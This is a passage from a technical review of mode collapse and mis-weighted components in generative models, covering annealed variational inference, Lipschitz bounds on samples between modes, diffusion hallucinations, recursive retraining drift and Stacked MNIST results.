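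Just below the critical distance, the vanishing weight eventually recovers, but the recovery time grows as e^(R²), so it is almost six times as long at R = 2 as at R = 1.5. Someone who stops training before the weight recovers can't tell the temporary collapse from a permanent one. The easiest remedy is to restart with another random seed, since the outcome depends on where the means begin. By the paper's estimate, this has a reasonable chance of working with fixed weights if the dimension is at most about R⁴, which is 81 for R = 3.

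*Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (Fogliani, Loureiro and Gabrié, 2026) fits a flattened target first. It raises the density to a power β well below 1, as in the Langevin methods described earlier, and increases β to 1 during training. The target had R = 3 and weights 0.8 and 0.2 in 512 dimensions. Without annealing, both means went to the heavier component, even when the model started wide enough to cover both. When β rose from 1/90 to 1 over 25 units of training time, the two means went to different components.

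While β is small, the model's two components repel each other, and they must move far enough apart before the target's pull takes over. They have too little time for this if β starts too high. If β starts too low, the means move apart very slowly at first, and β then has to rise too fast. Fogliani and colleagues derived a formula for the probability of collapse, which gives roughly one in six for the schedule above. They advise lengthening the schedule whenever the starting β is lowered.

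Even a successful run in their main experiment gives the smaller component two and a half times its proper share, because the model's weights stay at 0.5 each. They report the same trade-off with trainable weights, and with RealNVP normalising flows (networks that transform a Gaussian through invertible steps) on mixtures of two and five components. They counted a flow trained on two components as collapsed if its samples did not spread widely enough along the line between the centres. A flow could pass this test with 5 per cent of its samples in the component of weight 0.2, so the test detects mode dropping but not most reweighting.

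### Maximum likelihood at a high learning rate

Learning from data does not always prevent permanent collapse. In the test by Chen and colleagues described earlier, the learning rate affects whether one wide component ends up covering two equally weighted Gaussians. The table gives the entropy of the fitted weights, averaged over five runs, for ordinary maximum likelihood and for Chen and colleagues' method, natural-gradient EM. The correct entropy is 0.693.

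| Learning rate | Maximum likelihood | Natural-gradient EM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.660 |
| 0.01 | 0.687 | 0.691 |
| 0.001 | 0.669 | 0.692 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary training puts almost all the weight on the wide component. The entropy of the weights is 0.010, which corresponds to a weight of just over 0.001 for the other component. The forward KL does not heavily penalize this because the wide Gaussian covers every group of data. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that in every poor local minimum of this loss, some model components each cover several true ones, or several model components cover the same true one.

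A lower learning rate prevented the collapse here, but not in the next test, where a neural network outputs the mixture. The data follow two sine waves, which are equally likely at each input. Over five runs at each learning rate, the average entropy was 0.416 at 0.001, 0.555 at 0.0001 and 0.413 at 0.00001. These averages and their standard deviations are almost exactly what one would get if two, one and two of the runs, respectively, had collapsed completely and the others had found the right weights. Collapse in this test seems to have depended on the random seed.

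Natural-gradient EM kept both components in every setting. It divides the gradient of each Gaussian in the model by that Gaussian's weight and multiplies it by the variance. Dividing by the weight should remove the kind of delay that low-weight components have in flow matching, and multiplying by the variance helps a wide Gaussian move away from the middle. Both synthetic tests use equal weights, however, so they don't measure how well the method recovers a rare component.

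### Rebalancing, other optimisers and finite data

When a network learns rare components slowly, the obvious remedy is to show them to it more often or multiply their loss by a larger factor. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) tested loss reweighting on a classifier with four classes of digits, two of them rare. With the ordinary loss, accuracy on the rare classes began to improve only after about 100 steps. With the reweighted loss, all four classes improved at about the same time.

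A generative model must also keep rare components rare. Training on equal numbers of points from both components of the running example would remove the delay but teach the model weights of 0.5 and 0.5. One could switch back to the true proportions once the network has learned every component, but Brandon and colleagues did not test this or any other remedy.

In *Reweighted Flow Matching via Unbalanced OT for Label-free Long-tailed Generation*, Song, Gim and Choi (2025) reweighted a flow-matching model trained on photographs. Their method pairs noise with data in a way that underweights rare images, then multiplies each image's loss by the inverse of that bias raised to the power k. In theory, k = 1 restores the data distribution, while a larger k makes rare images more common than they are in the data. On a version of CIFAR-10 whose rarest class has a hundredth as many images as its most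 common, the method lowered the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of the difference between generated and real images, from 14.57 to 11.03. They also report more accurate class proportions. Their best results for rare classes come from k above 1, so some of the gain may come from deliberately changing the target distribution.

Brandon and colleagues suggest another optimiser, Muon, which evens out the singular values of each update so that weak directions move about as fast as strong ones. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) compared it with two other optimisers on image classifiers, with 20 times as many examples of the common classes as of the rare ones. All three were about equally accurate on the common classes, but Muon was better on the rare ones, especially early in training. It is still an open question whether Muon also helps a flow model learn a rare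 component sooner, and whether it leaves the final proportions intact.

The results of Brandon and colleagues mostly concern the loss for unlimited data, and their largest network has a single hidden layer. With 1,000 training points, a component of weight 0.01 has about 10 examples, give or take 3, so its share of the training set can easily be off by a third. How the learning time depends on the weight with limited data has not been tested, nor has whether the same law holds in the deep networks that generate images.

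## Samples that fall between the components

More training, more data or a better sampler can correct most of the errors in the component weights described so far. But samples also fall between the components because a neural network is a continuous function, and the noise it starts from is usually a single connected cloud. A continuous function maps a connected set to a connected set, so the output can't consist of two separate pieces.

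In one dimension, if a continuous generator maps one noise value to −5 and another to 5, then by the intermediate value theorem the noise values between them produce every point from −5 to 5. Those noise values have positive probability, so some samples land in the gap between the components.

### The smallest possible bridge

A generator can make the bridge thin by crossing the gap quickly. Its Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which it stretches the distance between two inputs, limits how quickly it can do so. To cross a gap of width d, it needs an interval of noise at least d/L wide. If the two components have equal weights and the noise is a standard Gaussian, this interval lies around 0, where the noise density is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The share of samples in the gap is therefore at least about

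0.4 d/L

If two unit-variance components are centred at −7 and 7 and the gap runs from −4 to 4, then d = 8. With L = 100, the interval of noise is 0.08 wide, and at least 3.2 per cent of the samples fall in the gap, compared with about 0.1 per cent of the data.

More noise dimensions do not reduce this minimum. Of all the ways to cut Gaussian noise into two parts of given probability, a flat cut has the least probability along its boundary, and a flat cut brings back the one-dimensional case. Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, used this fact to bound the precision α, the share of generated samples that lie where the data do. For two equal components a distance D apart, a generator that samples both equally must satisfy

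α + [D/(√(2π) L)] exp(−Φ⁻¹(α/2)²/2) ≤ 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When α is close to 1, so is the exponential, and the formula reduces to the one above.

Unequal weights move the cut to a place where the noise is less dense. For weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the cut is at −0.84 and the factor falls from 0.4 to 0.28. Additional components need additional cuts. If a generator with one-dimensional noise passes through the 25 components of the standard grid one after another, its 24 crossings take up about 7 d/L of the samples. Counting everything within three standard deviations of a mean as part of the component makes d 1.7, so a generator with L = 100 puts 12 per cent of its samples in the gaps. Noise with more dimensions allows a better layout, but Tanielian and colleagues prove that precision still tends to zero as the number of components grows, provided the components take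 up equal shares of the noise. Their upper bound is loose for small numbers of components, and for the grid with L = 100 it exceeds 1, the maximum possible precision.

### Bridges and dropped components

A generator can avoid producing samples between two components by leaving one of them out. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes this as a trade-off between covering all the components and keeping samples out of the gaps, and offers it as an explanation of mode dropping in GANs.

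Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, calculated how steep a generator must be to reproduce two Gaussians exactly. If both have standard deviation σ, their centres are D apart and one has weight λ, then

L ≥ σ exp[D²/(8σ²) − Φ⁻¹(λ)²/2]

For the running example, the required Lipschitz constant is about 190,000. In one experiment, several models were trained on 50,000 points from two equal unit-variance Gaussians at −10 and 10. Matching this mixture would need a Lipschitz constant of about 5 × 10²¹. A variational autoencoder, whose decoder turns Gaussian noise into samples in one pass, covered both components but put many samples between them. A GAN put few samples between them but missed parts of the data. For each model, the share of samples in the middle of the gap was close to the minimum possible for the Lipschitz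 constant it had reached.

Many GANs limit the generator's Lipschitz constant to keep training stable. When Salmona and colleagues set this limit to 1, the GAN concentrated on one component. With limits of 5, 15 and 25, it began to produce both components, but training became more prone to collapse. A GAN on this mixture therefore has to give up either coverage or stability. Tanielian and colleagues leave the trained generator unchanged and discard samples from regions where it stretches the noise most, since these samples are likely to lie on a bridge between components.

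### Normalising flows and noise with several modes

Normalising flows are invertible, so we can compute the density of their samples exactly and train them by maximum likelihood. In *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows*, Cornish, Caterini and colleagues (2019) proved that if the noise is in one piece and the target in two, the flow can approach the target only if its bi-Lipschitz constant, which measures how much the flow or its inverse can stretch distances, grows without bound.

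A mixture of Gaussians has positive density everywhere, so its support is, strictly speaking, connected. *Amortized Inference of Multi-Modal Posteriors using Likelihood-Weighted Normalizing Flows* (2025) notes this about its own test targets, but adds that well-separated modes come close to the impossible case of a disconnected target. Its flow matched a single-mode target almost perfectly but left thin bridges between the modes of the multi-modal targets.

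The limit applies most directly to residual flows, which cap how much each layer can stretch distances. If a layer can at most double distances, the running example needs at least 18 layers. Cornish and colleagues show a 10-layer residual flow that visibly places probability outside its two-dimensional targets, and a 100-layer flow that places less there.

Several remedies change the noise. According to the review *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019), the noise needs as many disconnected modes as the target. *Resampling Base Distributions of Normalizing Flows* (2021) draws points from a Gaussian and accepts each one with a learned probability, so training can create a gap in the noise. *Piecewise Normalizing Flows* (2023) clusters the data first and trains a separate flow on each cluster, so each flow's weight can be set from its cluster's count, as in the clustering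 workaround for score matching.

Cornish and colleagues keep the Gaussian noise but replace the single invertible map with a family of maps, and use a random number to choose the map for each sample. Points that one map would leave in the gap can then go elsewhere under another map. The density no longer has an exact formula, so they train on a lower bound. Their 10-layer version did better than an ordinary residual flow with 100 layers.

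Flow matching has the same limitation when it uses a deterministic sampler. *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026) describes the bridges between components as thin filaments and warns that in physics they may represent forbidden states. Flow matching can start from any distribution, so a mixture is a natural choice of noise, but *Is There a Better Source Distribution than Gaussian?* (2025) tries to explain why the Gaussian is hard to improve on.

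Luo, Cole and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching for Multimodal Distributions*, fitted a Gaussian mixture to the data and used it as the source. They found that this is not enough if training pairs noise and data at random, because a noise point from one component often has to travel to another and the paths still cross. Their method therefore picks a component for each data point according to its responsibilities and draws the noise from that component. In a ten-dimensional test with widely spread components, the squared Wasserstein distance to the target was 1.582 with Gaussian noise, 1.631 with mixture noise and random pairing, and 1.556 with mixture noise and matched pairing. The paths became 15 per cent shorter, but the gain in accuracy was small. The test did not count samples in the gaps between components.

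*Guidance Without Labels* (2026) also fits a mixture and couples it to the data, but it avoids retraining by reusing a velocity network already trained with Gaussian noise. The coupling adds only one gradient term to the velocity.

### Why many small steps make a thinner bridge

In Salmona and colleagues' experiment, a diffusion model covered both components and put fewer samples between them than the GAN did, even though the diffusion model's network had a much smaller Lipschitz constant. They think this is probably because sampling applies the network many times, and a calculation with the exact velocity supports this explanation.

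With equal weights and centres at ±5, the deterministic path from the section on sampling obeys

dx/du = 5 tanh(5ux)

Near the middle the velocity is about 25ux, so a small distance from the middle grows by a factor of e^12.5, or about 270,000, between u = 0 and u = 1. This factor equals the steepness that the formula of Salmona and colleagues requires for equal weights. But the velocity never changes by more than 25 per unit of distance, so it is much easier for a network to represent than a function that steep.

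A learned velocity may still be too smooth. If it changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, the whole path stretches distances by a factor of at most e^8, or about 3,000, and at least 0.03 per cent of the samples fall between −1 and 1, compared with about 0.003 per cent of the data. If it changes by at most 5 per unit of distance, the path stretches distances by a factor of at most 90, and at least 0.9 per cent of the samples fall there.

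One-step generators lack this advantage, because a single pass has to reproduce the whole steep map. In *SubFlow*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained the one-step method of Geng and colleagues on four Gaussians, two of weight 0.35 and two of weight 0.15. Its samples concentrated on the heavier components, and some fell between clusters. They attribute this to the averaging of velocities, which they say favours heavy components however many steps the sampler takes. That explanation is doubtful for this test, since the exact average velocity gives the right weights and their own flow-matching model covered all four components in 100 steps. The single step is the more likely cause. When they clustered the data and gave the network the target cluster as an input, it covered all four components in one step.

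### Mode interpolation in diffusion models

*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of samples that fall between the components in diffusion models. Researchers had already seen such samples in GANs and called them "mode mixture", according to *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025).

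Their main test has three equal Gaussians on a line, at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 points and drew 100 million samples, enough to make very rare errors visible. Some samples landed between neighbouring components, more than six standard deviations from any mean, where the training set had no points. Their histograms show these samples clearly but give no overall rate.

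Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, measured rates on similar mixtures with the same limit of six standard deviations. With three components at 1, 1.5 and 2 and a standard deviation of 0.035, about 52 samples in a million (0.005 per cent) fell outside the limit. On a grid of 25 Gaussians the rate was 1.18 per cent, more than 200 times as high. The one-dimensional rate looks low partly because the limit leaves a strip just 0.08 wide between components 0.5 apart. A limit of three standard deviations would leave a strip 0.29 wide, and the rate would be more than three times as high if samples were scattered evenly along the bridge.

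Aithal and colleagues trained on 25,000 to 500,000 points and found fewer samples between the components when they used more training data. They also found fewer when they used more sampling steps. Moving the third component from 3 to 4 reduced the number of samples between it and the second.

On their grid of 25 Gaussians, trained on 100,000 points, the stray samples appeared between nearest neighbours and not along the diagonals. When they rotated the grid by 45 degrees, this pattern rotated with it. Diagonal samples should be rare because the two coordinates of a grid are independent, and a sample on a diagonal has to be in a gap in both. If each coordinate is in a gap 0.6 per cent of the time, both are in only about 0.004 per cent of samples.

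Aithal and colleagues traced the samples between components to errors in the learned score. At low noise, the true score changes almost like a step between two components, but the learned score changes gradually, so it pushes samples near the middle too weakly toward either side. When they sampled with the true score, no samples fell between the components.

The effect of separation seems to contradict the bound of 0.4 d/L, which implies that a wider gap should contain more samples. The two agree if the network blurs the step over a roughly fixed distance, because moving the components apart then makes the step taller and so steeper. Suppose the blur limits the velocity's slope to 5 for centres at ±5 and to 10 for centres at ±10. The total stretch then rises from 90 to about 13,000, and the minimum share of samples more than four standard deviations from both centres falls from 0.9 to 0.04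 per cent, although the gap is six times as wide. Nobody seems to have measured how the blur depends on the separation, so this is only a plausible account.

They also proposed a way to detect gap samples. At every step, a diffusion model predicts the final clean sample. This prediction settles early for a sample inside a component but keeps jumping for one in a gap, where a small change in position greatly changes the predicted component. The detector computes the variance of the prediction over the last steps (15 in one dimension) and discards samples above a threshold. It removed 95 per cent of the gap samples on the line while keeping 98 per cent of the others, and 96 per cent on the grid while keeping 95 per cent. On photographs of hands, it removed 80 per cent of those with extra or missing fingers and kept 81 per cent of the others, measured on about 130 hand-labelled images. *When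 to Lock Attention* (2026) uses the same variance as a warning signal in video generation.

### Smooth scores or deterministic sampling

Bhosale and colleagues tested the smoothing explanation by varying the smoothness of the learned score. A stronger penalty on the network's weights made the score smoother, and more samples fell between the components. Training on fewer points had the same effects. The penalty experiment is better evidence than a comparison of score plots because it changes the network but not the mixture.

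Their remedy adds a term to the training loss that penalises a score with too little slope, most strongly at low noise. It cut the rate from 0.0052 to 0.0027 per cent on the line, but only from 1.18 to 1.08 per cent on the grid. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the same cause and sharpens the score between modes using its second derivatives.

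Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* that smoothing is not the whole explanation. Using the same trained network on a grid of 25 Gaussians, the deterministic sampler DDIM put more samples between the components than DDPM, the standard random sampler. The difference remained when DDIM took more steps, so skipped steps do not explain it.

Their theory assumes the exact score. Late in sampling, a sample is close to the line joining two noisy centres, and it moves away from their midpoint at a speed that falls to zero at the midpoint. A deterministic sample that is still close to the midpoint near the end therefore doesn't reach a component before sampling stops. With centres at ±5, for example, a sample 0.1 from the midpoint at u = 0.9 ends up about 0.5 from it. The random sampler's noise can push such a sample away from the midpoint, and the score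 then carries it to a component. With unequal weights, the point where the speed is zero shifts away from the midpoint.

The proof applies to samples that are already near the middle, and very few samples are there when the score is exact. In the same example, only about three in a million are within 0.1 of the middle at u = 0.9. Ashiq and colleagues note that the two samplers have the same distribution at every noise level if the score is exact, so neither can put more samples in the gap than the data have there. Some other error has to bring the excess samples to the middle, and a smoothed score is the obvious candidate. The sampler then determines how many of them escape. This explanation fits the results of both groups and the finding of Zhang, Liao and colleagues that errors in the learned velocity partly cancel along random paths.

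It also fits the remedy that Ashiq and colleagues tested. They started DDIM on the lines between components with nine steps left, then added a few DDPM steps, and fewer samples ended in the gaps.

### Gap samples inside the measured weights

A bridge of samples between two components is easy to miss in the measured weights because nearest-centre assignment divides those samples between the two components. The table uses the earlier example of unit-variance components at −7 and 7, with a generator that crosses the gap at a constant slope of 100. The generator crosses the midpoint at the noise value that makes the nearest-centre weights exactly right.

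| True weight of the smaller component | Samples in the gap | Gap samples among those assigned to the smaller component |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 0.2 | 2.2% | 5.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 10% |

The total variation over weights is zero in every row. The bridge to a rare component is thinner, but it makes up a larger share of the samples assigned to that component. In the last row, the component appears to have its full weight of 0.01, but only 0.009 of the samples are good. The distance limit recommended earlier shows the shortfall only if it is narrow enough to exclude the whole bridge. Papers use limits of three, five and six standard deviations, so their gap rates are not directly comparable.

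Correcting samples that fall between components can also change the component weights. According to the survey in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026), *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* pushes each sample towards its most probable class at every step. This moves a sample between components into one of them, but not necessarily one that has too few samples. On ImageNet photographs, Bhosale and colleagues compare this method's published precision of 0.75 and recall of 0.23 with 0.68 and 0.51 for their own method, and interpret the low recall as a sign of mode collapse.

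Filtering by variance also removes good samples. With 52 gap samples in a million, a filter as accurate as the one-dimensional detector would remove about 49 of them along with 20,000 good samples. If those good samples come mostly from the edges of components, the middle component of three would lose more than either outer one, because it borders two gaps. Aithal and colleagues do not report the component weights before and after filtering.

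## Models retrained on their own samples

A model trained on another model's samples learns the first model's errors as if they were features of the data, and adds errors of its own. This can happen by accident when developers collect training data from the web, which contains generated text and images. The component weights change from generation to generation even if every model learns perfectly.

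### Random drift

Suppose each learner gives every component a weight equal to its share of the training samples, then draws n new samples as the training set for the next learner. A Gaussian mixture fitted by maximum likelihood comes close to these weights when its components are well separated. If component k has weight w_k, its count in the next training set follows a binomial distribution, and its next weight is that count divided by n. Geneticists call this the Wright–Fisher process and use it to model how the frequencies of gene variants drift in a finite population. *Structural Drift* (2010) applied it to chains of learners.

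The expected weight of a component stays the same, but the actual weight varies around it with variance w_k(1 − w_k)/n. This variation reduces the diversity H = 1 − Σ_k w_k², which is the probability that two independent samples come from different components. The expected diversity in the next generation is

1 − Σ_k [w_k² + w_k(1 − w_k)/n] = (1 − 1/n) H

so the expected diversity halves about every 0.69n generations. In the running example with n = 100, the weight of the larger component has a standard deviation of 0.12 after ten generations, about three times the sampling error of a single one.

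A component that receives no samples in one generation is absent from all later ones. With n = 100, a component of weight 0.01 has a 0.99^100, or 37 per cent, chance of vanishing in the first generation and about an 84 per cent chance of vanishing within ten. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally proved in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) that a component with initial weight π_k survives t generations with probability at least 1 − exp(−nπ_k g_t), where g_t lies between 1/t and 3/t. The number of generations it is likely to last is therefore roughly proportional to nπ_k, its expected number of samples at the start.

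Eventually only one component is left, and the probability that it is component k equals π_k. In the running example, one chain in five ends with every sample in the smaller component. The average proportions over many chains would still be 0.8 and 0.2, although each chain ends with only one component.

Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, derived a formula for the time until the first component disappears. The probability that all of them survive τ generations is approximately

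Π_k (1 − e^(−2nπ_k/τ))

For 25 equal components and 2,500 samples per generation, the formula gives a 50% chance that at least one component is missing after about 56 generations. Benati and colleagues checked the formula on a small network that predicts sequences with 30 possible states, retraining it each generation on 100,000 samples of its own predictions. Over 100 chains, the first state disappeared after 311 generations on average, and the spread of times matched the formula closely. Resampling noise can therefore explain the whole effect, at least for a small network on a simple task.

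### Learners with a bias

Trained networks do not copy proportions exactly. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, compared several networks with the Wright–Fisher process. Recurrent and feedforward sequence models smoothed the distribution, giving some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost diversity more slowly than Wright–Fisher drift predicts. An image autoencoder sharpened the distribution toward the most common modes and lost diversity faster than predicted.

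One can imitate both biases by raising the weights to a power b in each generation, as temperature sampling does. The table gives the weight of the larger component in the running example, assuming enough samples that drift is negligible.

| Generation | Sharpening, b = 1.1 | Smoothing, b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.9999 | 0.54 |

This sharpening moves the weight by only two percentage points in a single generation, which would be easy to miss in a sample of a few hundred. But the shift is in the same direction every generation, and drawing more samples doesn't reduce it. A flow-matching model whose training stops before it has learned its low-weight components also has this kind of bias.

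Gilestro trained an autoencoder on the ten handwritten digits in three stroke thicknesses, thirty modes in all, some of them rare. After fifteen generations without real data, the autoencoder produced only one of these modes. Gilestro evaluates the smoothing networks by forward KL divergence instead of counting surviving modes.

### A solvable denoiser

Cui, Pehlevan and Lu (2025), in *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion*, traced one such bias to the network's architecture. They studied a diffusion-type model whose network has two layers and predicts the clean data point from a noisy one:

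f(x) = b x + (output of a few hidden units)

The data are a mixture of Gaussians in a high-dimensional space, with centres in a low-dimensional part of that space. When the dimension and the number of training samples grow together, a small set of equations describes both training and sampling exactly. On a mixture of two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions, a network with one hidden unit learned both components, and the distance to the data fell steadily during training.

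The error comes from b, a single number that the network uses for every direction and every noise level. If the network is trained only at the midpoint between noise and data, as in their experiments, b approaches 2Λ/(1 + Λ) with long training, where Λ is the average variance over all directions. If every direction has variance 1, then b = 1 and the generated variance is correct. Image data usually have a few directions with large variance and many with very little, so Λ is small. With Λ = 0.1, b is about 0.18. If sampling stops at time 0.98, as theirs did, the generated variance in the directions that the hidden units ignore is about 0.0017, which is about 60 times too small. A second model trained on these samples would produce a variance of about 0.0004 in those directions, which is the noise left over at the stopping time.

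Cui and colleagues call this loss of variance mode collapse. Here it counts as an error in the components' shapes, since no component has to be missing. Their retraining experiment uses a single Gaussian with the covariance of handwritten sevens, so there are no component weights to measure. The first model's output is too narrow, and the second model's is even narrower, with no meaningful structure. They suggest fixing b at a larger value instead of training it.

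They also prove that each generation's output belongs to the same family of mixtures, so their equations apply again to the next one. Since the family allows any weights, one could use the equations to follow the weights through many generations, but they do not report doing this.

### What the collapse experiments measured

*The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "model collapse". In early collapse, a model loses the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, it mixes up modes and converges to something that hardly resembles the data, often with very little variance. The paper illustrates the loss of tails with a mixture of two Gaussians centred at −4 and 4. In a finite sample, bins with an expected count below one are mostly empty, so a mixture with fatter tails can look the same as the original after resampling.

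The journal version, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), identifies finite sampling as the main cause. It also lists training procedures that do not find the best fit and networks that cannot represent the data. In its experiments on Gaussian mixtures, later generations increasingly produced samples to which the original model gave high probability, but complete collapse did not always occur. The article describes these results in terms of likelihood and variance and does not report component weights.

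Most of the theory also leaves out the mixture weights. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) proves that the covariance of a single Gaussian shrinks to zero. Suresh and colleagues study a mixture, but they fix its weights at ½ each and prove that the variance of its components tends to zero, so their model would end as two points with the correct proportions. In *A Theoretical Perspective* (2025), the two classes are equally likely and the model learns only their means and variances.

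Modes can also merge without any drift in the weights. *A Note on Shumailov et al. (2024)* (2024) repeatedly refits a kernel density estimate, which places a small Gaussian on every data point, and finds a single mode after 30 rounds. Sampling from the estimate means picking a data point and adding noise. With the bandwidth of 0.5 in the paper's code, each round adds 0.25 to the variance, so 30 rounds add 7.5, enough to merge two equal components up to 5.5 apart. The collapse comes entirely from this added noise, so unlimited data would not prevent it if the bandwidth stayed the same.

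*ForTIFAI* (2025) tries to delay collapse by discarding the most probable samples before each refit. Its mixture experiment discards the top 20 per cent by likelihood, and its plots show the structure lasting for noticeably more generations. However, the filter changes the weights. In the running example, the most probable fifth of the samples all come from the larger component, so one round reduces that component's weight from 0.8 to 0.75 and makes the component about 15 per cent wider.

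### Adding real data

Gilestro extends the drift calculation to training sets with m real samples and n generated ones. The diversity no longer falls to zero but settles at

H* m(2n + m − 1)/(n + 2nm + m²)

where H* is the diversity of the real data. When m is much smaller than n, this is about 2m/(2m + 1) of H*, regardless of n. One real sample per generation keeps two thirds of the diversity, and ten keep 95 per cent. Gilestro concludes that the number of real samples matters, not their share of the training set.

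The weights can still have large errors when 95 per cent of the diversity is kept. In the same calculation, the weight of component k varies around π_k with a standard deviation of √(π_k(1 − π_k)/(2m + 1)). With ten real samples per generation (m = 10), the larger component of the running example has a weight of 0.8 ± 0.09. For a component with π_k = 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.02, so the component is nearly or wholly absent in most generations and too common in a few. Gilestro's rule for rare items is stricter and requires m to be at least about 1/π_k.

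The conclusion that only the number matters holds for learners without a bias. For the sharpening learner above, with b = 1.1 and unlimited samples, the share of real data determines where the weight of the larger component settles:

| Real share of each training set | Final weight of the larger component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.82 |

The same distinction probably explains why Gilestro's autoencoder needed about 10 per cent real data to keep all thirty modes, while the exact copier needed 5 per cent to keep 95 per cent of its diversity. The recurrent network's error kept falling as the share of real data rose, across the whole range tested.

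*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that when each generation receives equal amounts of fresh real and synthetic data, the best weight on the real data is the reciprocal of the golden ratio, about 0.62. For the ideal learner, this makes the variance of a component's estimated mixture weight 38 per cent lower than it would be with the fresh real data alone. The synthetic data help because they carry information from the real data of earlier generations.

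### Keeping all earlier data

In practice, new data are usually added to the old data instead of replacing them. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2023 that pooling the data from all generations made the estimates for a single Gaussian more stable. The same reasoning applies to component weights. If the pool starts with n real samples and every generation adds n generated ones, each new batch makes up a smaller share of the pool and changes the weights less. The variance of a weight never exceeds about 1.64 π_k(1 − π_k)/n, where 1.64 approximates the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …. With n = 100, the weight of the larger component in the running example stays at 0.8 ± 0.05 however many generations are added, compared with 0.8 ± 0.04 for the original real data. No component in the original data can disappear, because its points remain in the pool.

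Without pooling, the training sets have to grow. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) shows that growth faster than linear prevents collapse, and tests training set sizes proportional to t^1.1 at generation t, over 2,000 generations. The last training set is about 4,300 times as large as the first. If the first had 100 samples, the ideal learner's weight of 0.8 would still have a standard deviation of about 0.1 by the last generation.

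These results concern error that grows without limit, but the original sampling error remains unless new real data arrive. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) studies a Gaussian model retrained in rounds. Each round adds samples from a mixture of the real distribution and the current model, then refits the mean and covariance to all the data collected so far. The paper gives conditions under which the estimates converge to the true values even though the share of real data tends to zero.

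If the batches are equal in size and a share a_t of batch t is real, the expected error in a component weight is multiplied by about 1 − a_t/t at generation t. The error therefore tends to zero whenever the sum of a_t/t is infinite, which is true even if the real share falls like 1/log t. However, convergence can be extremely slow. With a constant real share of a tenth, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many generations.

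*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves for regression that any fixed weight on synthetic data leaves an error that more data cannot remove. This is compatible with the 2026 result because it assumes synthetic data of fixed quality, whereas in the 2026 setting the model that generates the synthetic data improves as the pool grows. With fixed quality, if a tenth of the training data always comes from a model with weights 0.7 and 0.3, a learner of the running example estimates the larger weight as 0.79 instead of 0.8, however many samples it sees.

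Pooling greatly slows the collapse of a biased learner but does not stop it. When the sharpening learner with b = 1.1 trains on a growing pool without new real data, the weight of the larger component rises from 0.8 to about 0.9 in 100 generations. Without a pool, the same learner reaches that weight in five generations.

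## What the synthetic tests imply for models of real data

Nobody knows how many modes a collection of photographs has or the weight of each, so researchers who want to extend a result from Gaussians to images often start with an intermediate dataset.

### Stacked digits

The most common of these datasets is Stacked MNIST, whose stacked handwritten digits form 1,000 equally likely classes. *Inclusive GAN* (2020) begins with this dataset because its classes are unambiguous, whereas modes in real data are hard to define.

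In 2017, Srivastava and colleagues reported that DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, covered 99 of the classes, and Lin and colleagues got 79 with their own version. Packing raised the count to 1,000 in all ten runs. The table adds some results from *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025), which proposes a simplified modern GAN. The KL is the reverse KL over classes. The last column, 1,000 e^(−KL), is the number of classes that a model with the same KL would cover if it generated each of them equally often.

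| Model | Classes covered | KL | Equally used classes with the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, Srivastava and colleagues | 99 | 3.40 | 33 |
| DCGAN, Lin and colleagues | 79 | 4.50 | 11 |
| DCGAN with packing | 1,000 | 0.06 | 942 |
| StyleGAN2 | 940 | 0.42 | 657 |
| Adversarial score matching | 1,000 | 1.49 | 225 |
| Modern GAN baseline | 1,000 | 0.029 | 971 |

Adversarial score matching covers every class, but its class proportions are much worse than those of StyleGAN2, which misses 60 classes. With 26,000 samples, a class that gets a tenth of its proper share still has a 93 per cent chance of appearing at least once.

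If the 2025 test also used 26,000 samples, the modern baseline is only 0.010 above the sampling floor of 0.019. An excess of that size means class weights are typically off by about 14 per cent. The packed DCGAN's excess of 0.041 corresponds to about 29 per cent.

The 2025 paper's full table lists 992 classes and a KL of 0.28 for PacGAN, worse than Lin and colleagues' own figures, while its DCGAN row repeats the 2017 numbers. The table therefore mixes results from different set-ups, and coverage depends heavily on the set-up. Lin and colleagues' DCGAN covered 79 classes when the discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size and 488 when it was half the generator's size. They also cite Metz and colleagues' finding that a plain GAN can learn all 1,000 classes if its discriminator is large enough.

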